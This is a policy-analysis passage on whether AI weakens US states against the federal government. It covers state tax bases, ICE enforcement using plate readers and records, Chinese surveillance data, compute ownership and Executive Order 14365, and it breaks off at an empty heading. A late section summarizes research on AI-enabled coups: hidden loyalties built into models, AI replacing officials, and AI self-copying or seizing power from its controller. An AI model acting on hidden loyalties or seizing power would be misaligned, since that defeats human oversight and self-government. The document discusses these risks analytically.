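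In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), seven Supreme Court justices found that Congress had unconstitutionally coerced the states. Congress had told them to extend Medicaid to more adults or risk losing all their Medicaid money, including what they already received for existing patients. Chief Justice John Roberts called this "a gun to the head" because a state could lose more than 10 percent of its budget.

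The court has never said where the line falls between half a percent and 10 percent, so Congress can attach many small conditions that each stay below it. The two rulings also don't stop Congress from cutting a programme for every state, and they take time to enforce. If an agency holds up a payment, as threatened with broadband money over state AI laws, the state has to manage without it until a judge rules, which a state with its own revenue can do for longer.

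### Which taxes depend on wages

Personal income taxes bring in a little over a third of American states' tax revenue, and general sales taxes a little under a third, according to recent Census Bureau figures. Taxes on corporate profits bring in about a tenth. Property taxes matter little to the states but supply about 70 percent of local governments' tax revenue. Some states differ greatly from these averages. Texas and Florida, for example, have no personal income tax, and Oregon has no general sales tax.

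Australian states depend on wages in another way. They have not taxed income since the federal government took over that tax in 1942. Their largest tax, which employers pay on their wage bills, raises about 30% of state tax revenue. Most of the rest comes from taxes on land, property sales, motor vehicles, insurance and gambling. Federal grants provide nearly half of the states' total revenue, but an independent commission recommends how to divide the largest grant, so the federal government has less freedom to use this money to punish a state.

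| Tax | What happens if wages shrink and profits grow |
|---|---|
| Wage and payroll taxes | Revenue falls directly |
| Sales taxes | Revenue falls if workers spend less and the owners of AI firms shop elsewhere |
| Property taxes | Revenue grows where firms build data centres, but may fall where offices empty |
| Profit taxes | Revenue grows, if the rules assign the profit to the state |

A hypothetical example, not drawn from a published study, shows how a state could become more dependent on central transfers without any change in the law. The state has a budget of 100, with 45 from wage taxes, 30 from sales taxes and 25 from transfers. AI then turns a fifth of the taxed wages into profit that the state cannot tax, so wage tax revenue falls by 9, to 36. If the central government fills the gap, transfers rise from 25 to 34 percent of the budget.

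If the centre refuses to fill the gap, the state has 91 to spend, and transfers account for 27 percent of that. It is less dependent than in the first case but has to cut services by 9 percent. If sales taxes also fall by a tenth and the centre covers both losses, the transfer share reaches 37 percent. A state that could tax the new profit at the same rate as the old wages would lose no revenue.

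### Which state gets to tax a profit

When a company operates in several states, each state uses a formula to decide how much of the profit it may tax. Most American states once gave equal weight to the company's property, payroll and sales in the state, but most now count only sales.

Suppose an AI company makes $1 billion in profit in the United States, and State A has 60 percent of its property, 80 percent of its payroll and 10 percent of its sales. The old formula averaged the three shares, so A could tax 50 percent of the profit, or $500 million. The sales formula counts only sales, so A can tax only $100 million. States changed the rule to attract employers, since hiring more people in a state no longer increases the share of a company's profit that the state can tax.

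The sales formula could help states that have no AI industry, because they can tax a company's profit in proportion to what their own residents and firms buy from it. This would reduce the loss in the hypothetical example. But it can be hard to tell where a customer uses an AI service, for example when a bank with offices in 30 states buys a single subscription. States also collect no profit tax from an unprofitable company, however much it sells.

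Other federations still use payroll to divide a company's taxable profit between places. Canadian provinces generally divide it half by wages and half by sales, and German municipalities divide it mainly by wages. Under both rules, a place that hosts a large data centre with few staff can tax little of the profit. Germany has already made an exception for wind and solar farms, which employ hardly anyone.

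### What to tax if labour income shrinks

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, ask what a government should tax if machines come to do nearly all valuable work. In their model, as capital's share of output approaches 100 percent, the maximum revenue from a wage tax approaches zero. For example, a 30 percent wage tax raises 18 percent of output when workers receive 60 percent of output, but only 3 percent when they receive 10 percent.

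They recommend relying on consumption taxes first. A constant consumption tax works like a tax on wages plus a one-off tax on existing wealth, because people pay it whenever they spend either. It therefore reaches the owners of capital without discouraging new investment. Governments could also tax AI services directly, for example by charging for each token, the small unit of text a model processes. But they should tax only AI services that consumers buy, since taxing those that businesses use would distort production.

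Korinek and Lockwood would also tax rents, which are returns above what an investor needs to make an investment worthwhile. Land, radio spectrum and unique datasets can all produce rents. They would leave taxes on compute until a later stage, when AI systems absorb much of the economy's output for purposes other than human consumption. In a simple version of the model, the best yearly tax on AI capital then equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4 percent. (Korinek has an unpaid seat on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic, which had no input into the analysis, according to the editor's note to Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*.)

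The model has only one government, so it does not cover which taxes a state should collect. The first stage looks manageable for American states because most already have a sales tax they could extend to more services, and they could also tax land, which cannot be moved. The later stage looks much worse. Since AI models can move so easily between states, only the national government could tax that capital effectively, and the states would depend on whatever revenue it chose to share.

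The paper's preparatory measures include sovereign wealth funds, which would invest public money in AI companies. A state could set up its own. Alaska has put part of its oil revenue into a sovereign wealth fund since the 1970s, and the fund's earnings now pay for much of the state's budget.

### Maryland's digital advertising tax

In 2021 Maryland became the first state to tax digital advertising. The tax applied to a company's revenue from advertisements shown in the state, whether or not the company made a profit. AP's *Maryland tax court voids digital ad tax* (2026) reports that the rate ranged from 2.5 percent for companies with more than $100 million in worldwide revenue to 10 percent for those with at least $15 billion. The state expected the tax to raise about $250 million a year for its schools.

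Technology companies sued over Maryland's digital ad tax, and in 2025 a federal appeals court struck down a provision that stopped them from telling customers about the tax. By July 2026 Maryland had collected about $535.5 million, according to *Maryland digital ad tax struck down* (2026), by the tax-software company Avalara. Because of the lawsuits, the state had spent none of the money.

On 14 August 2026 the Maryland Tax Court ruled against the state's entire digital advertising tax and ordered refunds for Apple, Google and the streaming service Peacock TV. It relied partly on the Internet Tax Freedom Act, a federal law that forbids states to tax online commerce more heavily than similar commerce by other means. Congress passed the act in 1998 as a three-year measure and made it permanent in 2016, as Mondaq's *Ad Infinitum* recounts. Maryland argued that digital advertising was a new kind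 of business, but the court decided the comparison should rest on purpose, and that an online advertisement has the same purpose as a billboard. It also objected that the rate depended on a company's worldwide revenue.

Maryland also argued that the federal act violated the anti-commandeering rule, according to National Law Review's *Digital Advertising Gross Revenue Tax Comprehensively Struck Down by Maryland Tax Court*. The court applied the act anyway. The rule does not stop Congress from overriding state laws when it regulates commerce. A state's power to tax is a form of constitutional autonomy, in that Congress did not grant it, but Congress can still close off a promising tax base.

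Maryland appealed in September to reinstate its digital ad tax (MediaPost, *Maryland Seeks To Reinstate Digital Ad Tax*, 2026). Illinois, Utah and Washington have passed similar taxes, and an industry group has already sued Illinois (Talwani, *Lawsuits Challenge New Ill. Taxes On Digital Ads, Social Media*, 2026).

A state could probably satisfy the federal act by taxing all advertising equally, but local shops and newspapers would then pay too. Korinek and Lockwood's argument counts against both versions, because businesses, not consumers, buy advertising. A tax on AI services alone might fail for the same reason as Maryland's. If a state taxed wills drafted by AI but not those drafted by lawyers, a court could well find the two services similar.

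### Data centres

Loudoun County, Virginia, has the world's largest cluster of data centres. It taxes the buildings and, at a much higher rate, the computers inside them. In 2024 the Virginia legislature's audit commission found that data centres provided about 31 percent of the county's local revenue.

This is own-source revenue, but it is not fully secure. Computers lose value quickly, so the county depends on companies replacing them. The state legislature could also change what the county may tax, because Virginia's counties have only delegated powers.

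Virginia itself gives up revenue by exempting data-centre equipment from sales tax. The exemption saved companies $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year, according to the same commission. How much revenue the state actually lost depends on how many data centres would have come anyway. In 2019 the commission estimated that about 90 percent of the exempted investment would have gone elsewhere without the exemption. If that is right, Virginia could never have collected most of the $928 million. More than 30 states offer similar exemptions.

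But the investment might have gone elsewhere only because other states offered exemptions too. If every state ended its exemption, most of the data centres would still need to be somewhere in the country. The states would have to act together, though, and each gains by keeping its exemption after the others end theirs. In September 2026 Maryland's governor called for an end to his state's exemption. *Md. Governor Calls For Ending Data Centers' Tax Exemption* (Koklanaris, 2026) describes him as the latest of several governors to turn against these tax breaks as the midterm elections approached.

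### California's windfall

One objection is that AI could make some states richer and more independent. California is the best test so far, and its revenue has risen a great deal. In November 2025 the state's nonpartisan Legislative Analyst's Office projected an $18 billion shortfall for the coming budget year. A year later it projected a shortfall of only about $2 billion for the following budget year, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *California’s budget outlook has improved, but state remains vulnerable to market downturn* (2026). The outlook improved mainly because tax revenue rose, partly from a stock market boom linked to AI, though spending cuts also helped.

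Little of the growth in California's tax revenue came from taxing company profits. In the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Initial Comments on the Governor's May Revision* (2026), personal income tax revenue rises from $131.3 billion in 2024–25 to $152.4 billion in 2025–26, while corporation tax revenue rises from $41.8 billion to $45.3 billion. California taxes residents' gains as ordinary income when they sell shares, and it also taxes the shares that technology companies give their staff. Tax withheld on stock pay at some of the largest companies made up about 10 percent of all income tax withholding in 2025, up from just over 6 percent three years earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California's growing dependence on AI tax revenue creates budget volatility* (2026). The number of technology jobs in the San Francisco Bay Area fell over roughly the same period.

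California has therefore avoided the loss in the hypothetical example, at least for now, because it can tax AI wealth when it reaches residents. But the top 1 percent of earners pay nearly half of the state's personal income tax, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI stock gains boost California revenue by $11 billion* (2025). These earners can move to another state, and their income depends on the stock market.

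California also spends more than it raises, even during the boom. The state's analyst expects deficits of more than $15 billion a year after the next budget, and of more than $30 billion if the market crashes in 2027, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State analyst warns of devastating budget deficits in California* (2026). The state owes nearly $30 billion that it borrowed to balance earlier budgets. In May the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) warned that a bust like the dot-com bust could cause a $100 billion revenue shortfall.

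These are forecasts, and revenue has recently beaten expectations. The governor's finance department replied that the June budget was balanced for two years. Voters have also made the state's finances somewhat safer. In November 2026 they let it save up to 20 percent of its general tax revenue, twice the old limit, and made a temporary income tax on top earners permanent, as CalMatters' *Becerra faces a $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms* (2026) reports. Still, if a crash came during a dispute with Washington, California could need federal money when it most wanted to refuse federal demands.

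### Rich states, poor states and joint refusal

Even if California's windfall lasts, most states have no comparable group of AI employees and shareholders to tax. This inequality could make it harder for the states to refuse federal demands together.

The earlier example of a governor deciding whether to refuse a central demand shows why. In that example, a state lost 4 if it complied, 1 if a joint refusal succeeded and 6 if a joint refusal failed, so a governor refused if he thought the chance of success was above 40 percent. If ten governors all put that chance at 50 percent, all ten refuse.

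Suppose AI enriches three of the states and makes the other seven more dependent on transfers. If a refusal fails, a rich state loses only 5, because it can replace some of the lost grants, while a poor state loses 10. The rich states will refuse if they put the chance of success above 25 percent, but the poor states will refuse only if they put it above 67 percent. If all ten still put it at 50 percent, only the three rich states refuse, and the centre wins if it backs down only when six or more refuse. The rich states may foresee this and comply too.

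Rich states could help the others by paying for lawyers and research that a whole coalition uses, as large states already do in joint lawsuits. In principle, they could also lend to a state whose grants the national government has stopped. But they would be competing with a government that taxes their own residents and can spend the money on states that comply.

Poorer states might also have good reasons to side with the centre. If most AI wealth ends up in a few places, national taxes and grants may be the only way for the rest of the country to share in it. A governor who accepts the money can pay for schools and hospitals the state could not otherwise afford, and voters may well prefer that to a stronger position in a future dispute with the centre.

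## Whether AI lets the centre enforce its orders without local officials

A state with plenty of its own money can keep paying officials who refuse federal demands, but their refusal achieves little if the federal government no longer needs them. The argument that AI will make them unnecessary has four steps:

1. Carrying out a central order takes many people.
2. Many of those people work for subnational governments, or might refuse for reasons of their own.
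3. AI can do their work, or supply the information that only they had.
4. Refusal therefore loses much of its force.

American immigration enforcement is a good test because the federal government wants help that many states and cities will not give, and it has spent heavily on enforcing immigration law without them.

### The anti-commandeering rule

*Prigg* let northern states keep their officers out of slave catching, but the Supreme Court developed the modern anti-commandeering rule much later. In 1976 it protected the states' "traditional governmental functions" from Congress. In 1985 it abandoned that test as unworkable, according to the Constitution Annotated (2022), an official commentary.

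The court tried again in *New York v. United States* (1992). Congress had told states to pass certain laws on radioactive waste or else take ownership of it, and the court held that Congress could not force a state to legislate. *Printz v. United States* (1997) extended this rule to officials, striking down a law that made local police run background checks on handgun buyers. The Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court Bets Against Commandeering* covers *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), in which the court held that Congress also cannot forbid a state to pass a law. That case concerned a federal law that stopped states from legalizing sports betting.

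One reason for the rule is that voters should know whom to blame. If Congress could make sheriffs enforce an unpopular law, voters would complain to the sheriffs, who would also have to pay for enforcing it.

Congress can still enforce its laws with federal officers, or pay states to help. *Printz* left open whether Congress may require states simply to hand over information. A 1996 law says states and cities may not stop their employees from telling the federal government about a person's immigration status, and courts have disagreed on whether the law is valid. In July 2025 a federal judge in Chicago dismissed the Justice Department's suit against Illinois's non-cooperation laws, ruling that the Constitution protects the state's choice not to take part. For now, though, states are better protected against having to lend their officials than against having to hand over their records.

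### Officers, jails and fingerprints

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the main deportation agency, had about 10,000 officers and agents at the start of 2025. State and local agencies had nearly 788,000 full-time sworn officers when the Bureau of Justice Statistics counted them in 2018, or about 79 for each of ICE's. ICE has since grown because of funding rather than software. In January 2026 the Department of Homeland Security said ICE had 22,000 officers and agents, which lowers the ratio to about 36 state and local officers for each of ICE's.

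Local police also run the jails. When ICE wants someone in a jail, it asks the jail to hold them for up to two extra days. Courts have mostly treated these requests as voluntary, and many cities refuse them unless a judge has signed a warrant. ICE then has to find the person later, at home or at work.

A city that refuses to cooperate with ICE does not hide the people in its jails from the agency. Jails send fingerprints to the FBI to check for criminal records, and since 2013 the FBI has passed fingerprints from every part of the country on to Homeland Security. A city can't stop this without giving up the criminal record check. ICE therefore stopped needing local officials to tell it who was in jail long before capable AI, but an ICE officer still has to reach the jail before the person is released.

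The federal government can also find state and local agencies willing to help. By late 2025, more than 1,000 had agreements with ICE that let their officers do some immigration work. National Guard troops are a poor substitute, as *Trump v. Illinois* showed. In Minnesota, the government instead sent about 3,000 federal officers in the winter of 2025–26, roughly five times the Minneapolis police force, but it can hardly do that everywhere at once.

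The claim that central orders need many people holds up well here, but the claim that those people must be local is only partly true. Invented figures can illustrate what AI might add. Suppose ICE needs 3 hours to collect a person from a helpful jail and 2 hours for paperwork. If the jail refuses, officers need 12 hours to find the person, 6 to arrest them and 2 for paperwork. Suppose AI then cuts the search to 2 hours and the paperwork to 1.

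| | Hours per arrest | Arrests in 20,000 officer hours |
|---|---|---|
| Jail helps, no AI | 5 | 4,000 |
| Jail refuses, no AI | 20 | 1,000 |
| Jail helps, with AI | 4 | 5,000 |
| Jail refuses, with AI | 9 | about 2,200 |

In this example, refusal prevents three-quarters of the arrests without AI and a little over half with it. AI lets ICE make more than twice as many arrests in the refusing city. Even if searching and paperwork took no time, refusal would still halve the number of arrests, because an arrest on the street takes twice as long as collecting someone from jail.

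### Licence plates

Cameras that read licence plates could do much of the searching. The United States has close to 150,000 of them, according to *A Defense Attorney Playbook For Challenging Flock Evidence* (Lerer 2026), and most come from one company, Flock Safety. The software records each plate and the car's make, model and colour. Depending on the settings, a police department can search other departments' cameras across the country. The system can also check every passing plate against a "hotlist" of wanted vehicles. *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?* (Maass 2026) raises the possibility that police are looking for immigrants this way.

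NPR's *Some cities are ditching license plate readers over immigration surveillance concerns* (2026) reports that many city officials later found out they had been sharing more Flock data than they knew, and that federal agencies, including the Border Patrol, had searched their records. Flock says that each customer alone decides who sees its data. Stanley's *I'm Hearing About More Pushback Against Flock* (2025) describes local officers running national searches for ICE. A city could therefore refuse ICE access and still help it find a car, if a police department in another state ran the search.

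State laws have not reliably closed these routes. By September 2026, 27 states had laws on plate readers, and California's forbids sharing plate data with federal or out-of-state agencies, according to Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras And Their Contracts Can (And Do) Have State-Specific Provisions*. In October 2025, California sued one of its own cities, El Cajon, for sharing data with police in other states. Illinois restricts the use of plate data for immigration enforcement, but in August 2025 its secretary of state said Flock had let Customs and Border Protection search Illinois cameras. Flock acknowledged running pilot programmes with federal agencies and paused them.

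NPR counted at least 30 localities that switched off their Flock cameras or cancelled their contracts between the start of 2025 and February 2026. Flagstaff, Arizona, first left the national and statewide search networks, limited data sharing to two local agencies and cut storage from 30 days to 14, but residents kept objecting and the city later dropped the cameras. Hillsborough, North Carolina, ended its contract over wording that might have let Flock give data to any government if Flock believed in good faith that it needed to.

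Withdrawing deprives police of cameras they use to find stolen cars and suspects. It is still rare, since more than 5,000 agencies have contracts with Flock.

In these cases, data was used to get round a local refusal, although it is unclear how many immigration arrests followed. The AI was fairly simple, since it only had to read license plates and recognize cars. Making the records of thousands of police departments searchable from one place probably mattered more.

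### Voter rolls and benefit records

States have kept better control of their voter rolls, which they store themselves, but judges ruled for them on narrow legal grounds. According to ProPublica, the Justice Department based its first seven suits on election laws that require accurate lists, and judges found that those laws did not entitle the department to copies of the rolls.

The next 19 suits relied on Title III of the 1960 Civil Rights Act, which covers records that "come into" an election official's possession. In Michigan's case, the Sixth Circuit held that this did not include a database the state had built itself. The judges compared the state to a baker who buys flour and eggs but makes the cakes, Law & Crime's *Appeals court says DOJ wants to seize voter rolls* reports. A judge in Maryland pointed out that Title III forbids changing the records it covers, while election laws require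 states to keep their voter lists up to date, so on the Justice Department's reading a state would commit a crime by making the updates those laws require.

These rulings interpret statutes, and Congress could pass a new one. Congress also has more power over federal elections than over most state business, so the anti-commandeering rule might not protect the lists.

The federal government has had more success obtaining benefit records, some of which it already held. In 2025 the Department of Agriculture demanded that states hand over personal details of everyone receiving food assistance, and threatened to withhold money from those that refused. More than half the states complied. Others sued, and in October a federal judge in San Francisco blocked the demand against them while the case continued.

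With Medicaid records, by contrast, states never had the chance to refuse ICE, because they had already sent the data to the federal health department for another purpose, as the programme requires. In June 2025 that department gave some of the records to immigration officials. A judge stopped this in August for the states that had sued. In December he allowed ICE to receive basic details such as addresses, but not medical information.

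AI might make such records more useful, for example by matching an address in one database with a car in another and an employer in a third. This is an inference, since none of these lawsuits depended on what AI could do with the data. But this possibility gives a state a reason to think about how much data it sends to Washington, even in years when nobody is asking it to refuse.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

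The best statistical evidence on whether AI weakens resistance comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied the facial recognition that Chinese police bought in the 2010s. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so the results describe the effects of older technology.

They took 9,267 protests, public demands and threats from a database of news reports for 2014 to 2020, and compared them with government purchases recorded in nearly 3 million contracts from 2013 to 2019. They did this quarter by quarter for each prefecture, a level of government below the province.

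When unrest in a Chinese prefecture rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. Something else might have driven both, so the researchers also looked only at the unrest they could predict from local weather, such as thunder and rain, on days when people were protesting elsewhere in China. That raised the estimate to between 0.35 and 0.38. Police departments that bought the technology also hired fewer officers a year later, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. This suggests that AI replaced some patrol work, which would have to happen for the centre to enforce its orders without local officials.

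It was harder to tell whether the technology reduced protest, because troubled places bought more of it. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at weather that usually brings people out to protest, and found that it had less effect where the police already had more AI. One standard deviation more AI reduced the effect by a quarter, and by half where police had also bought more high-resolution cameras. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference, so the result probably does not just reflect modern or well-run local government.

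Although the weather was random, prefectures chose how much AI to buy, and those that bought more may have suppressed protest in other ways too. The estimate of a quarter is also imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from almost nothing to about a half. The researchers do not claim that China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

The main analysis leaves out contracts signed by the central and provincial governments, so it mostly shows prefectures using AI to control their own residents. That could help a captured centre, because local officials often refuse orders when residents protest. But the centre still depended on local police to buy the systems and act on the results.

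### Replacing everyone a ruler needs

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar go much further in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). They note that no one can seize or hold a country alone. Even a dictator needs soldiers, tax collectors and engineers, who can refuse to cooperate, as German civil servants did during the coup of 1920. If AI systems could do these jobs and obeyed whoever controlled them, a leader could ignore people who refused.

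*AI-Enabled Coups: How a Small Group Could Use AI to Seize Power* describes three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI loyal to him personally. A developer could build a secret loyalty into its systems, which other institutions would then adopt without knowing. Or a small group could have sole use of AI better than human experts at strategy, hacking and designing weapons. The paper's proposed safeguards include AI that refuses to help with a coup, independent checks for hidden loyalties, and shared access to the most powerful systems.

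If they are right, a province's officials lose their leverage, as everyone else does, and the province loses any help it might have had from sympathetic soldiers or federal staff. But this is a forecast, and no government has yet replaced its army or civil service with AI. The immigration example suggests that the people who search files are much easier to replace than the people who make arrests.

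A reply in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that a leader who enforced his orders through AI instead of officials would have to trust the AI, with few people left to keep it under control. If the AI had aims of its own, he would have made it easy for it to take power from him. This risk might deter a cautious leader, but if he went ahead, a province would lose its autonomy whether he kept power or the AI took it.

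*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because a regime cannot jail or frighten software, which can also move and copy itself quickly. This is a real problem with hostile AI agents outside the regime's control, but less of one with systems on the regime's own servers, which it can retrain or switch off.

The centre would still need people to build, install and repair these systems, and they could refuse too. But there would be far fewer of them than there are police officers and clerks now, and they would probably not answer to local voters.

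### Arrests, mistakes and audits

AI helps the centre most with orders it can carry out entirely by computer, such as stopping a grant, cancelling a licence or freezing a payment. Closing a polling station or guarding a prisoner still requires people on site. Robots may eventually change that, but so far local officials keep most of their power to block physical work by refusing to do it.

Mistakes also create work. *Appeals court deals biggest setback yet to Trump DOJ's demands* (Sneed, 2026) reports that the Homeland Security system the Justice Department planned to use on voter rolls has a reputation for false alarms, especially about naturalized citizens, because its data can be out of date.

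Suppose a state has 5 million registered voters, of whom 500 are not citizens. A check that finds all 500 but also wrongly flags 1 percent of the citizens produces a list of about 50,500 people, 99 percent of them citizens. At half an hour per name, reviewing the list would take 12 or 13 officials a year. If the error rate falls to one in 10,000, the list shrinks to about 1,000 people, half of them citizens, and one official could review it in three months. Greater accuracy would protect voters but also let the centre manage with less help from the state.

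All this assumes that the centre wants to get the answer right. A captured centre might skip the checking, since wrongly removing its opponents' voters would help it. Then only a court could protect those voters, and it would have to act before the election.

States could use AI to check on their own police as well as to prepare lawsuits. Flock's system records which agency made each search and the reason it gave, so software could read millions of entries and flag those that look like immigration work. In 2026 Maryland passed two laws to keep plate data away from federal immigration enforcement, but Phillips points out in *Maryland Built a Legal Wall Against ICE Surveillance Data* that no independent auditor checks whether the laws work.

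Such an audit could be cheap, but an officer who wants to help ICE can enter a false reason for his search. To catch him, the state would have to compare his searches with records of later immigration arrests, which the federal government holds.

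## Who controls compute and models, and whether American states may regulate them

A state that wants to audit its police with AI needs a model and the chips to run it, and will usually rent both from a company. The company could cut the state off, perhaps under pressure from the national government. But AI companies need land, electricity and customers, and states can pass laws on how these companies build and sell their products. Since 2025 the Trump administration has tried to override many of those laws.

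### The ownership of AI supercomputers

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected public data on about 500 of the largest AI computing systems since 2019. Companies owned less than 40 percent of the computing power in 2019 and about 80 percent in 2025. The share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60 percent to about 15 percent. Three-quarters of the total was in the United States and 15 percent was in China.

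The data cover only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, so a single large system can shift the shares. But governments publish more about their machines than companies do, so the true corporate share may be higher.

The leading system in 2019 was Summit, a US government machine for scientific research that cost about $200 million. By March 2025 it was Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI had built in Memphis, Tennessee, with 200,000 chips. Colossus cost about $7 billion and needed 300 megawatts, as much power as 250,000 households use. Pilz and colleagues projected that the largest system would need about 600 megawatts by mid-2026, which was too low. Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking of the largest AI data centres put Colossus 2 at about 946 megawatts.

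If costs keep doubling every year, the leading system in 2030 will cost about $200 billion, more than the annual budget of any state except California and New York. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned about $725 billion in capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. No state can match that, and the federal government does not own most of the computing capacity. A president who wanted to use that capacity against the states would need the companies' cooperation or a way to compel it.

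### Public computing in New York, California and Catalonia

Some subnational governments have started to build their own computing capacity. New York's Empire AI is a group of public and private universities that share a computing centre in Buffalo, funded by more than $500 million from the state and private donors. Its second machine, announced in 2025, was to have 288 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. xAI's Colossus had about 700 times as many chips, although they were older and slower. Empire AI exists for academic research, so a state agency that lost its commercial supplier could not simply move its work there.

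California is further behind. A 2025 state law set up a group to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute and report by 1 January 2027, but the plan goes ahead only if the legislature funds it.

The MareNostrum 5 supercomputer in Barcelona is much larger than either, with 4,480 advanced Nvidia chips. The European Union paid about half the cost. The Spanish government owns 60 percent of the organization that runs it, the Catalan government owns 30 percent, and a university owns 10 percent, so Catalonia could hardly count on it in another dispute with Madrid. However, researchers there have trained and published language models in Catalan, and the Catalan government can run copies on any suitable hardware.

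### What a supplier could do to a state

Suppose a state benefits office once needed 400 caseworkers to decide 40,000 claims a month but needs only 100 with a rented AI model. If the supplier withdraws the model, those 100 caseworkers can decide only 10,000 claims, and the backlog grows by 30,000 a month. The governor would have a strong reason to settle whatever dispute caused the withdrawal. If the office can switch to a model of its own that makes caseworkers 80 percent as productive as the rented one did, the backlog grows by only 8,000 a month, and hiring 25 more caseworkers would stop it growing.

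A supplier can also constrain a state without withdrawing its service. It can raise the price when the contract ends, retire a model version the state has spent months testing, or forbid certain uses.

The supplier may be under pressure too. Google removed the Catalan referendum app in 2017 because a court ordered it to. American AI companies depend on Washington for export licences and contracts, and a president can also influence them informally. Lau and colleagues report that Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive and that the board reinstated him 11 days later, in November 2026, after President Trump and Vice President Vance pressed the directors to take him back. That dispute did not involve the states, and nobody has yet reported the federal government forcing a supplier to cut off a state. But a president with that much influence over the leading chip company might well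 be able to force one to.

Falling prices and open-weight models reduce this danger. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of using a model about as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold in about two years. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best models overall. Running such a model also takes far less hardware than training it. Many large open-weight models each need only one server with eight advanced chips, so even Empire AI's 288 chips could serve several agencies.

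A four-month lag hardly matters when a state uses a model to read benefit claims, but it could matter a great deal if the state had to protect its election network from an attacker with the newest model.

States also depend on someone continuing to publish good models. Many of the best have come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, whose app Texas, New York and Virginia banned from government devices in early 2025. An agency that runs a published model on its own servers does not send data to China, but it may be unable to find a flaw the developer hid in the model. The federal government could also restrict the publication of new models. It could not easily recall copies that states had already downloaded, though these would gradually become outdated.

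### Texas pauses data centres

Texas showed in 2026 how much control a state has over new data centres. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, ordered an audit of every data centre applying to join the state's power grid (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). Large users had asked to connect an estimated 474 gigawatts (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). That is more than five times the grid's record demand, although many such requests never lead to a finished data centre.

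This pause did not cover all new data centres, although Abbott said it did. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott orders TCEQ to pause environmental permits for data centers* (2026) reports that the grid operator, ERCOT, said it could stop only projects of at least 75 megawatts. Companies could still go ahead if they built their own power plants or were in parts of Texas outside ERCOT's grid. On 21 September Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing air and water permits too.

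Even then, advocacy groups found that some construction permits were being issued. Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that the agency suspended those permits, shut down its automated filing system and made companies apply on paper.

Abbott lost his bid for re-election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised to keep the pause until legislators passed new rules. The environmental agency resumed issuing permits later that month, before the audit was published. One of the first went to SpaceX for a $24 billion data centre, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

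The state also had trouble getting companies to disclose information publicly. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that 95 percent of the projects answered the audit's questions, but only six of more than 400 had agreed by 3 December to let ERCOT publish their individual answers. ERCOT was due to finish the audit on 10 December, and Hinojosa takes office in January.

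Texas has an unusual advantage because its main grid lies almost entirely within the state, which puts it mostly beyond the reach of federal energy regulators. Other states have less control over electricity but still decide where companies can build, and local governments can also refuse projects. The board of Loudoun County, Virginia, which gets much of its revenue from data centres, voted in September to pause new applications, according to a headline in DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*.

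Abbott was worried about electricity and water, and he was not resisting Washington. The power to pause new data centres would be less useful in a dispute with the federal government, because a pause does not affect those already running, and a company can build in another state or on federal land and still sell its services to Texans.

### The moratorium and the executive order

A valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can state in the text that the federal law overrides state law, or a court can find that this is implied. A president cannot override state law alone, but a federal agency sometimes can if Congress has given it the power.

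In 2025 Republican leaders in Congress tried to use a clause in a large budget bill to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, led the effort.

President Trump then acted without Congress. When he signed an order in December 2025, he said that AI companies needed "a central source of approval" and could not go to California, New York and other places, Bloomberg Law's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* reports. The text of the White House's *Executive Order 14365* (2025) uses three federal powers against state AI laws:

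- **Lawsuits.** The attorney general must set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- **Money.** The Commerce Department must deny some remaining broadband funds to states whose AI laws it finds "onerous". Other agencies must consider making grants depend on a state's promise not to enforce such laws while it receives the money.
- **Agency rules.** The Federal Communications Commission must consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must explain when state laws conflict with the federal ban on deceiving consumers.

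The broadband condition looks legally weak under *South Dakota v. Dole*, because Congress did not mention state AI laws when it created the programme. The order's rationale is that a patchwork of state AI laws would hold back applications that need fast networks, which is only loosely connected to the grant's purpose. The condition applies only to funds left over from building the networks, and only as far as federal law allows.

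According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue over the order. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, two of them Republicans, opposed the plan for a national disclosure standard.

The order also directs White House staff to leave certain state laws alone when they draft a bill for Congress. These include laws on child safety, the state's own AI purchases, and data centres, apart from general permitting reforms. States therefore face less federal opposition when they act as buyers or landlords than when they regulate AI companies. A state's contracts could require a supplier to give long notice before withdrawing, or to provide a copy of the model that the state can run itself.

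### Colorado rewrites its law

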